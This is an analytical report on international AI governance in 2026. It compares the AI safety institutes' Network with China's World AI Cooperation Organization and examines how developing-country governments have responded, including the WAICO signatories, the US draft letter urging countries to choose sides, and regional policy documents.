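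Chinese evaluators might also be unable to publish findings that embarrassed their government. According to DigiChina, the state supervises all the institutions in China's counterpart body. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the body's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that it had no dedicated staff or budget. If the body discovered that a model from a favoured Chinese company could help someone make a biological weapon, it might have to withhold the result. Its membership in the network could then lend credibility to Chinese models that nobody had honestly tested.

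These are serious arguments, but they are much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. The Network has not been especially fast. Its first best-practice guide came out 20 months after its first meeting and drew heavily on an existing American draft. The Network also has no shared risk thresholds to protect. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observes that Canada, the US, the UK and the EU have similar approaches based on rights and democratic values, but define levels of risk differently. Adan and colleagues think the Network should let others decide how much risk is acceptable.

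The confidentiality argument is strong for tests of unreleased models, but individual institutes arrange those directly with companies, not through the Network. It is much weaker for a guide that the Network intends to publish anyway. Similarly, state control is a good reason to be wary of Chinese test results, because outsiders have to trust the tester when they can't reproduce a score. It is a much weaker reason to ignore Chinese comments on methods, such as how to keep test logs, because outsiders can try those methods themselves.

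Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takes technical advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the US's main allies. A politically mixed group can evidently help produce a technical document. But the report reviews evidence and doesn't involve joint testing, so it doesn't show whether such a group could handle secrets.

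### China's seat and developing countries' voice

A common reply to the charge of Western bias is that Kenya and Singapore are members. Their membership, along with that of Japan and South Korea, makes "Western" an inaccurate label and "American-aligned" a better one. It is weaker evidence that developing countries have a voice, because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world per head. Singapore does have real influence in the Network, and its institute wrote one of the papers published alongside the July 2026 guide, on how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them.

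Kenya's influence is harder to see. The country is the only African member, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out, and one government can't speak for a continent of 54 states. The paper proposes an African AI safety institute to represent the continent's priorities in international discussions. Adan and colleagues also suggest regional institutes, so that each country doesn't have to pay for its own. The EU already represents Germany and Italy in the Network in a similar way.

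Admitting more developing countries might change what the Network works on. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) criticize the safety institutes for concentrating on the most advanced models and neglecting systems already in use. They found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of such systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the Latin American public sector alone.

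One of their own audits examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children, and the auditors concluded that in practice it mainly detected poverty. A better test for biological weapons knowledge would not have addressed that problem. The auditors delivered their report in 2020, but it was never released.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the foundation of Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they stand to gain from demand for them. They wrongly credit the International AI Safety Report to the Network. But their explanation of the shortage doesn't depend on either point. They think the main problem is that nobody with power over these systems requires or pays for audits, and they look to development funders to change that. If they are right, seats in the Network would help only a little.

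Admitting China would help even less. Okolo and Raji treat China as an exception among developing countries and group its technology companies with America's as the dominant ones. They cite figures that put China's share of the world's AI patents at 69.7% and the US share at 14.2%. A Chinese delegate would represent a major AI-developing country with products to export, and its interests may differ a good deal from those of a country that buys them.

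China nevertheless presents itself as acting for developing countries. Xi Jinping described WAICO in July 2026 as an answer to "the call of the Global South", Xinhua reported. Some governments may welcome that, but it doesn't make a Chinese seat a substitute for their own. The two questions come apart when one looks at existing and possible arrangements:

| | Few developing countries | Many developing countries |
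|---|---|---|
| **Without China** | The Network | The African Union's AI strategy |
| **With China** | A US–China agreement on AI incidents | The panel advising the International AI Safety Report |

The Network could therefore resolve one complaint without resolving the other. Admitting Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria would make it look much less like a club of rich countries, but China would still be outside. If it admitted only China, it would include both of the largest AI powers, but Nigerian regulators would have no more influence over its tests than before.

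## What has China proposed, and what is the World AI Cooperation Organization set up to do?

China made its first general proposal for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. An action plan followed in July 2025, a white paper in June 2026, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) treaty in July 2026. China called for AI testing in both the Initiative and the action plan, but WAICO's published priorities mostly concern helping developing countries obtain and use AI.

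### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing, at a forum for countries in Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a short declaration of principles, with no members, staff or budget.

One of the principles is respect for national sovereignty. Under it, companies that supply AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries they supply, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion in another state or interfere in its internal affairs. A government could apply this principle by insisting on testing foreign models itself before they go on sale, or by turning away foreign researchers who want to test its police force's facial recognition system.

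China also said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It objected to exclusive groups, drawn along ideological lines, that obstruct other countries' AI development. The target was more likely the American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's speech, than the Network, which didn't exist yet. The objection also fits the controls better, since comparing test methods doesn't stop anyone from building a model.

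China's Initiative proposes a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with each level managed differently. It does not specify who would run the tests, which dangers they would cover, or whether one country should accept another's results. A government could comply by testing its own companies' products without international cooperation.

China also supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how its diplomats then spent much of 2024 at the UN. The General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building, in which about eighty countries and UN entities take part and which runs seminars and other events.

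### The Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO, July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its thirteen points cover topics including safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The preamble, in a translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good". China also recognised the UN as the "main channel" for building a fair system of governance, according to Basu.

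Guey and colleagues, working from the official Chinese text, list six principles in the plan: AI should benefit people, respect each state's sovereignty, serve development, stay safe and under control, be fair and inclusive, and advance through open cooperation. They conclude that the plan mainly emphasises sovereignty, development and openness. That is a fair reading of the list, but the plan itself is more specific about safety. It calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, for governments to share information about threats, and for ways of responding to emergencies. This is the closest that China's proposals come to international incident reporting. The plan also supports work on standards through existing bodies such as ISO and IEC, so China was not asking other countries to abandon them.

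The plan is still a set of aims, with no deadline for the testing system and no organisation assigned to run it.

At the same conference, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. The proposal had few administrative details, as Basu points out, which left outsiders room to guess at its purpose. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, an article in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described it as a body that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability (whether different systems work together). The magazine also expected it to offer training, form research partnerships and share open-source models.

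Xi took up the idea on 1 November 2025, less than a year before the signing, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally proposed it at a multilateral leaders' summit. Xi hoped that members would cooperate on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards".

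### The white paper, June 2026

On 17 June 2026, the Chinese government's information office held a press conference on a white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. Officials announced there that they were speeding up preparations for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, called the organisation "a concrete action" in response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

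Fudan University's account of the event, held only a month before the signing, says that everyone is welcome to join but doesn't explain how WAICO would hold votes, raise money or employ staff.

### What the WAICO agreement sets up

China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the agreement creates an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. Because it is created by treaty, WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the Network, whose members have only declared an intention to cooperate.

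SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the most detailed description of the agreement's contents. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. According to SESEC, any state can join, whether or not it is a democracy or has an AI safety institute.

A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It can also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so the US could in principle attend without joining. SESEC mentions no equivalent for companies, universities or campaign groups. This is a notable gap, because much of the expertise in testing AI models is outside government.

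Neither SESEC's account nor the ministry's record of the signing covers how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation, or how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. WAICO's ability to act independently of Beijing depends partly on these rules, especially the voting rule. If each state has one vote and a majority decides, a coalition of small countries could outvote China. A consensus rule would give every member a veto, and votes weighted by financial contributions would probably favour China.

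WAICO is an independent organisation, not a UN agency, and the UN can't appoint its head or direct its work. An AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's report on the launch places it "outside the UN system". WAICO's members do commit themselves to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the signing. In 2023 China backed UN discussions about an international AI institution. Three years later it founded its own and undertook to support the UN through it.

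### Three priorities

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO, starting with capacity building. Members are to exchange policies, cooperate on technology, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries can share in the benefits of AI. China was already doing some of this through an AI centre for the BRICS countries, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and another with Laos. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand this network.

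According to Caixin Global, Xi's further offers at the July 2026 conference included 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. These are China's own pledges, so they depend on its budget and not on a decision by the Council.

WAICO's next priority is to match countries that want AI for a particular purpose with organisations that can provide it. It would also encourage members to build open-source software together. An agriculture ministry in Zambia, for instance, might ask for a tool that identifies crop diseases from photographs. WAICO could find a developer, help adapt the tool to local crops and arrange training for the ministry's staff.

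This could be very useful to the ministry. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so Chinese companies are likely to be the main suppliers and could profit too. A country that adopts a supplier's models and software often adopts its technical standards as well. SESEC compares the arrangement to Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

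Basu is more suspicious, and argues that China wants to spread a state-centred approach to AI as well as sell technology. For example, a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever a customer used it. Buyers therefore have good reason to test such a model in their own languages and on their own political topics. The example is weaker evidence about WAICO itself, since a country can buy a Chinese model without joining the organization.

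The third priority is to help the UN play a larger role, partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on digital cooperation) and the Sustainable Development Goals. Two months before the signing, Basu expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Diplomats do this in many organisations, and it would be compatible with the stated aim of supporting the UN. It would also give China considerable influence over what the members ask for.

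### Does the agreement cover testing?

None of the published summaries of the agreement mentions a power to test AI models or a duty to report incidents. SESEC lists safety among the aims, saying members are to reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but this aim does not create a procedure. The summaries might have left out an article on testing. However, a power to test other countries' models would be the most striking provision in the treaty, and SESEC, a project concerned with standards, would be unlikely to overlook it.

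WAICO is more likely to become involved in testing through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Six members of the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, signed the agreement, so the RCC's account probably reflects what those governments expect.

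How much "harmonising technical standards" would matter for safety depends on which standards members agree on. A common format for weather data would have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Members could do more for safety by agreeing on how many languages a tester must cover before calling a chatbot safe, or which tasks to use when checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The Council can create working groups, so it could probably start one on testing methods without amending the treaty.

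According to Caixin Global's summary, Guterres used the conference to call for governance standards that countries would mutually recognise, covering model testing, risk identification and liability. There is no sign that WAICO's members have taken on this work.

On the available evidence, WAICO is mainly a development and trade body with some room to work on standards. It does not do the same job as the Network, and a country could belong to both without contradiction. Kenya already does. It has been in the Network since the Network's launch, and it signed the WAICO agreement in July.

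### Ratification, and whether WAICO is operating

Eight more states signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members.

Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows that a government intends to join. The state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in the one-sentence *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2026).

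Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Guo described the ratification as a commitment to setting up the organisation and promised that China would push for it to begin real operations. He said its focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and did not mention testing.

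WAICO was not yet operating in early November. It probably had no treaty in force either, because agreements among dozens of states normally need several ratifications and China's was the first. SESEC had reported in the summer that the organisation was still settling its leadership. On 15 November, *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, still referred to preparations for setting it up. By early December, no announcement had appeared of a first Council meeting, a head of the Secretariat or an opening date.

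This is not unusually slow for a treaty body less than five months after the signing, but it means that admirers' and critics' claims about what WAICO does are still predictions.

| | The Network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Voluntary statement of intent | Treaty, ratified first by China |
| **Who may join** | No published criteria | Any state |
| **Organs** | A coordinator, but no known secretariat | Council and Secretariat, not yet operating |
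| **Main purpose** | Better methods for testing advanced AI | Wider access to AI, especially in developing countries |
| **Results by December 2026** | Joint tests and published guidance | None announced |

### Where WAICO fits among other AI bodies

The fullest attempt so far to compare WAICO with other AI bodies is the June 2026 paper in which Guey and colleagues classed the Network as "values-gated". They chose fifteen cases to represent four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies such as the UN, regional strategies from the Global South, and a Chinese-led cluster. They coded each case from a public document.

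Guey and colleagues mapped the cases on two of the measures, membership breadth and orientation. Membership breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. Orientation subtracts the marks for rights and safety from those for sovereignty, development and openness, with each principle marked 0, 0.5 or 1. They also gave each case up to five points for formality, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

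These are the scores for nine of the fifteen:

| Body or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
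| Bletchley summit and declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| The Network | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that the bodies that screen members by shared values are the same ones that lean towards rights and safety, as shown by negative scores. All four bodies they classed as values-gated do have negative scores: the Network, the Council of Europe convention, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. But so do four others that have no values test. One of these is the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed and which has the same score as the Network, so a group can evidently emphasise safety without leaving China out.

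Guey and colleagues' main claim is that WAICO would be the only organisation to combine open membership and a focus on development without a values test. The only other case they place in the same category is China's own 2023 Initiative, which is a declaration rather than an organisation.

How many other texts share the Chinese Initiative's position depends on where one draws the line. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and scores +1.0, half a point below the Initiative. That is the smallest possible difference, equal to a coder marking one principle as strong instead of moderate. The scale also favours positive scores, since it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

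Choosing the cases to represent four blocs also makes it more likely that the map will show blocs. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the coding involves judgement and that they have not yet formally checked whether different coders would agree. They defend leaving out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership that works on the digital divide, on the grounds that it is a technical agency and not a general body for AI governance. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty quite narrow.

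The finding about formality needs updating. Guey and colleagues coded WAICO before the signing, from China's proposal, but coded several of the other cases from negotiated legal texts. They gave WAICO one point out of five because it had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose. It now has a founding agreement, a list of signatories and at least a plan for a Secretariat, so its score would rise. The Network's three points look too high, because Adan and colleagues found no secretariat and no formal procedures in 2024.

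Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO will compete with Western bodies, complement the UN, or coordinate the positions of developing countries. They think the last fits the evidence best. This is consistent with the agreement's emphasis on capacity building and with WAICO's lack of any known power to enforce rules.

They also made three predictions, and the signing provides a first test of them. They expected most members to be developing countries, and most signatories are. They expected no political condition for joining, and SESEC reports none. Finally, they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are both members of it and on SESEC's list of 37 signatories. This last prediction adds little to the first, however, because a body that attracts mostly developing countries would share few members with a group founded mostly by rich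 ones.

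## How have Global South governments responded?

Many developing countries signed the WAICO agreement within weeks of its launch, and a few of them also belong to American-led groups. Governments have said far less about the Network. Most evidence of their views on it is indirect and concerns AI governance as a whole.

It is easy to read too much into this evidence. A government that signs the WAICO agreement presumably sees some benefit in belonging, even if only good relations with Beijing. But signing doesn't amount to rejecting the Network, since a country can join both. Official statements include only the reasons a government is willing to publish. A UN vote can reveal a preference between two proposals if states had to choose between them.

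### Who has signed

WAICO began with 29 signatories on 16 July 2026. The conference that opened in Shanghai the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Dozens of governments therefore probably attended without signing.

Nine more countries joined China's AI alliance within about a month, bringing the total to 38, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Fudan University names eight of the nine: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. All eight signed on 30 or 31 July.

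It is difficult to check the total against an official list. The record of the July ceremony from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the number of signatories but names only China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. SESEC's unofficial list stops at 37. Reuters gave a partial breakdown by region, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reprinted. Adding Fudan's eight names to it gives this picture:

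| Region | 16 July | Later signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | 12 | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |
| Region unclear | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All** | **29** | **9** | **38** |

One of the original 29 has no region because Reuters' figures add up to only 28. The missing country may be China itself.

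Ten African states signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, whereas only six of Africa's 54 states had joined any of the seven AI initiatives whose membership the UN advisory body counted in 2024. The comparison slightly favors WAICO because some of the seven were never open to African governments, though critics of those initiatives object to that exclusion. About three-quarters of African states have still not signed the WAICO agreement.

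Southeast Asia is better represented. At least seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam.

WAICO doesn't seem to have grown since August. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) still gave the number of founding members as 38 in November, when China became the first of them to ratify. That figure might leave out countries that signed later, because it counts only founding members. If membership did stall, one possible reason is an American draft letter, leaked in mid-August, that warned countries against joining rival groups.

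### Why they say they signed

The published reasons for joining WAICO are mostly about development. Cameroon's telecoms regulator, ART, says the country is still drafting its AI laws, designing training courses and building infrastructure. In *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026), it presents membership as a way to use AI to drive economic and social change while keeping Cameroon in line with international standards. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected its commitment to AI and strengthened its partnerships abroad, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026).

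Neither explanation mentions the Network, model testing or exclusion from Western groups. This is evidence, though weak, that resentment of the Network was not a major motive, at least for those two governments. Both explanations come from announcements of good news, and a ministry that had signed to please Beijing would be unlikely to say so.

Some people in Asia view China's role with some detachment, and a government can value China's help without accepting it as a spokesman. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", as quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The diplomat also said that China had been making progress in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their AI skills and capacity.

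Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel at the Shanghai conference that governance should not begin with regulation and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities AI offers, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026). If many governments agree, a group that works only on testing will have limited appeal to them, whether or not China is a member.

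### India and the other absentees

India sent a delegation led by a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. India's World reports that India is the only founding member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, to stay out of WAICO. The magazine attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. These are the magazine's explanations, not a government statement, but they are plausible because Chinese and Indian troops fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and India banned dozens of Chinese apps soon afterwards.

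India belongs to neither WAICO nor the Network, so its absence from one is not evidence that it supports the other side.

Indian companies are less wary of Chinese technology. Many use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to save money. Industry executives quoted by Nikkei Asia said these models could cut deployment costs by a factor of ten. Some start-ups develop a product on an American model and then switch to a Chinese one.

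Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that access to foreign technology "can be shut down overnight", whether it is American or Chinese. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of China's best models, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it but might not get the next version.

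The Indian government wants to depend less on both countries but has been slow to spend its AI budget. It spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees allocated for the year ending in March 2026. India is not a member of WAICO but will still have to deal with it, because China plans to expand the organisation through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both.

India's choice shows that a government's general outlook doesn't reliably predict its position. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides developing countries into four types by their AI capability and their priorities. It puts India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same type because all four want to shape their own technology and rules. Yet Brazil signed the WAICO agreement and India didn't. Relations with Beijing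 seem to explain the difference better than attitudes to AI governance do.

The other absences are harder to interpret. Of the UN's 193 member states, 38 have signed, and many of the rest may not have decided yet. India's World observes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has signed, which is broadly right if it means America's closest allies. But Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan, all on the magazine's list of founders, are designated major non-NATO allies of the US, so friendly relations with Washington evidently did not rule out signing.

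### Kenya and Kazakhstan

Kenya appears to be the only country in both the Network and WAICO, but the evidence for its WAICO signature is limited. An India's World article prepared with AI assistance lists Kenya as a founder, but neither the Chinese ministry's record nor Reuters' partial list names it. A statement from the Kenyan government would be better evidence.

If Kenya did sign, this fits its AI diplomacy elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with India and Italy to design and deploy AI systems across Africa (TechArena, 2026). The partnership runs through a G7-endorsed AI hub and also involves the UN's development agency. Kenya was thus working with Western governments on testing, with India and the G7-endorsed hub on building AI systems, and soon afterwards with China on WAICO.

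This approach makes practical sense. The Network can help Kenyan officials learn to test models, and WAICO promises training and technology, though it has yet to deliver any. No member of the Network has publicly objected to Kenya's signature.

Kazakhstan, which isn't in the Network, is on both sides of a different divide. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition that the US launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. Kazakhstan has large mineral reserves, and the State Department welcomed it as the first member from Central Asia.

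Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also travelled to Washington to sign a broader American statement on cooperation, according to the government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. In July, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Since the same minister signed both, doing so was probably deliberate policy rather than a failure of one ministry to consult another.

Reuters found no other country that had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and reported that Kazakhstan's decision set off alarm bells in Washington.

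### The American draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement" in June to choose between the American and Chinese groups. In the draft, the department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately".

The draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It did not name China or WAICO. An unnamed American official told Reuters more plainly, "you can't have it both ways."

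The threat was exclusion from the American-led coalition. For a member of Pax Silica, this could mean losing access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the AI Opportunity Statement offers much less, since its signatories only declare a common purpose and a shared vision with the US. Pax Silica had 25 signatories, so at least ten of the 35 governments had never signed the declaration the letter was defending, and it is unclear what they stood to lose.

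China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances". Chinese state media were harsher. In the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market.

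The draft was undated, and the State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Next Web reported in the week after the leak that the letter had not been sent. It is unclear whether the department sent it later or changed the wording first. The draft is good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it can't show how governments respond to a formal demand. Kazakhstan's embassy did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

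### Do governments separate Pax Silica from the Network?

The draft letter does not concern the Network, which has no role in supply chains, investment or export controls. The US State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department's testing institute takes part in the Network. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, the Network would not change.

A small ministry with a few people working on AI could easily conclude that Pax Silica and the Network are two parts of one project. Pax Silica's seven founders were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and all except Israel are also in the Network. American officials have described both groups in terms of competition with China.

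Commentators differ on how closely to link Pax Silica and the Network. Li criticised Pax Silica in terms that critics also use about the Network, predicting "two separate sets of AI standards", although Pax Silica mainly deals with chips and minerals. India's World treats Pax Silica as an American supply-chain programme and the AI summits, from which the Network grew, as a separate effort led by advanced economies.

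These are the views of a Chinese trade expert and an Indian magazine, not of governments. Kenya's apparent membership of both the Network and WAICO suggests that at least one government sees no conflict between them. Kazakhstan's case can't show whether governments see a conflict, because it has never been in the Network. If Washington sent the letter, a government's decision to stop or continue working with the Network's members on testing would be better evidence.

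### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, so there is no record of which governments supported or opposed each one. It adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development on 21 March, and a Chinese-led one on international cooperation in building AI capacity on 1 July.

The Chinese resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, compared with more than 120 for the American one. This rough comparison suggests somewhat more support for the Chinese text, which is unsurprising because it was devoted to helping developing countries.

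Most governments evidently did not regard the American and Chinese resolutions as competing proposals. Given how many co-sponsors each had, at least 67 of the UN's 193 members must have co-sponsored both. China sponsored the American resolution, and the US supported the Chinese one.

The two texts were also fairly similar in substance. Cai and Guan point out that the American resolution, too, dealt with the digital divide and developing countries' capacity. A government could endorse both without losing anything, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and neither called on it to give anything up. The American draft letter of 2026 would have called on governments to give something up.

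### What 327 documents say about taking sides

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), by Turobov, Coyle and Harding at the University of Cambridge, is the broadest study of regional attitudes. It examines 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, and 71 from the G20.

A language model helped sort the texts by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They also mapped which forums shared which themes, counting a link only when a forum mentioned a theme at least eight times.

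All four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education, work, climate policy and gender equality, but they often addressed problems in different ways. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC recommended supervised trials of new systems and policies, while the African Union committed itself to data that better represents African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. They argue that countries can cooperate on this basis without adopting a single model, and conclude that the "global majority" rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing.

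That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The US and China both belong to APEC and the G20, which together produced 143 of the documents (44%). The study describes the majority that rejects the choice as representing 62% of the world's GDP, but that figure is APEC's share, which includes the American and Chinese economies. Joint statements also tend to play down disagreements, because every member has to accept them.

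The ASEAN and African Union documents are better evidence, since neither power is a member of those bodies. ASEAN promised to "collaborate" with the US on compatible AI governance frameworks and supported collaboration with India on skills and infrastructure. In the same year, it only "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative and capacity-building plan. Turobov and colleagues see this as a deliberate strategy of dealing with every major power without committing to any.

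The difference in verbs is weak evidence that ASEAN was warmer towards Washington, because the American wording comes from a joint leaders' statement devoted to AI and the Chinese wording from the chairman's statement of a general summit. ASEAN's members have since gone further with China individually, and most had signed the WAICO agreement by August 2026.

The African Union's documents put more emphasis on independence. The AU wants African countries to help design global rules instead of receiving them, and worries that they will be shut out of the profits from AI if they don't control their data. But it has also asked the EU to share its experience of AI frameworks and worked with UNESCO on training for African media.

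Both organisations complain about exclusion. The African Union noted in a 2024 text that "most meetings are held in cities in developed countries", which are expensive to travel to. This complaint is about access as much as politics. Inviting China would not address it, but holding some meetings in Nairobi would help.

ASEAN's Secretary-General made a broader complaint in October 2024, saying that AI was developing in a few countries and could affect most of the world's people "without their participation or consent". In the same remarks, he misstated the UN advisory body's figures, saying that only seven of 193 states took part in major AI governance initiatives. Those seven had joined all the initiatives in the UN's sample, and another 68 had joined at least one. The mistake shows that the UN's count had already spread widely among officials, and that some took it to mean more than it did.

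### Is testing what they want?

Testing AI models is not among the ten themes that the four forums share, though some documents discuss it. ASEAN's guide to AI governance warns that AI systems are "quickly outpacing monitoring and validation tools", and that a system that learns through use may behave differently over time. However, the guide focuses on systems already in use, while the Network concentrates on testing the most advanced models.

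African priorities differ more sharply. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, groups risks under four headings, which Okolo and Raji set out:

- environmental damage, such as electronic waste and the demands that data centres make on water supplies
- failures of the systems themselves, including bias, discrimination and poor data protection
- wider economic and social harms, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
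- threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of native knowledge

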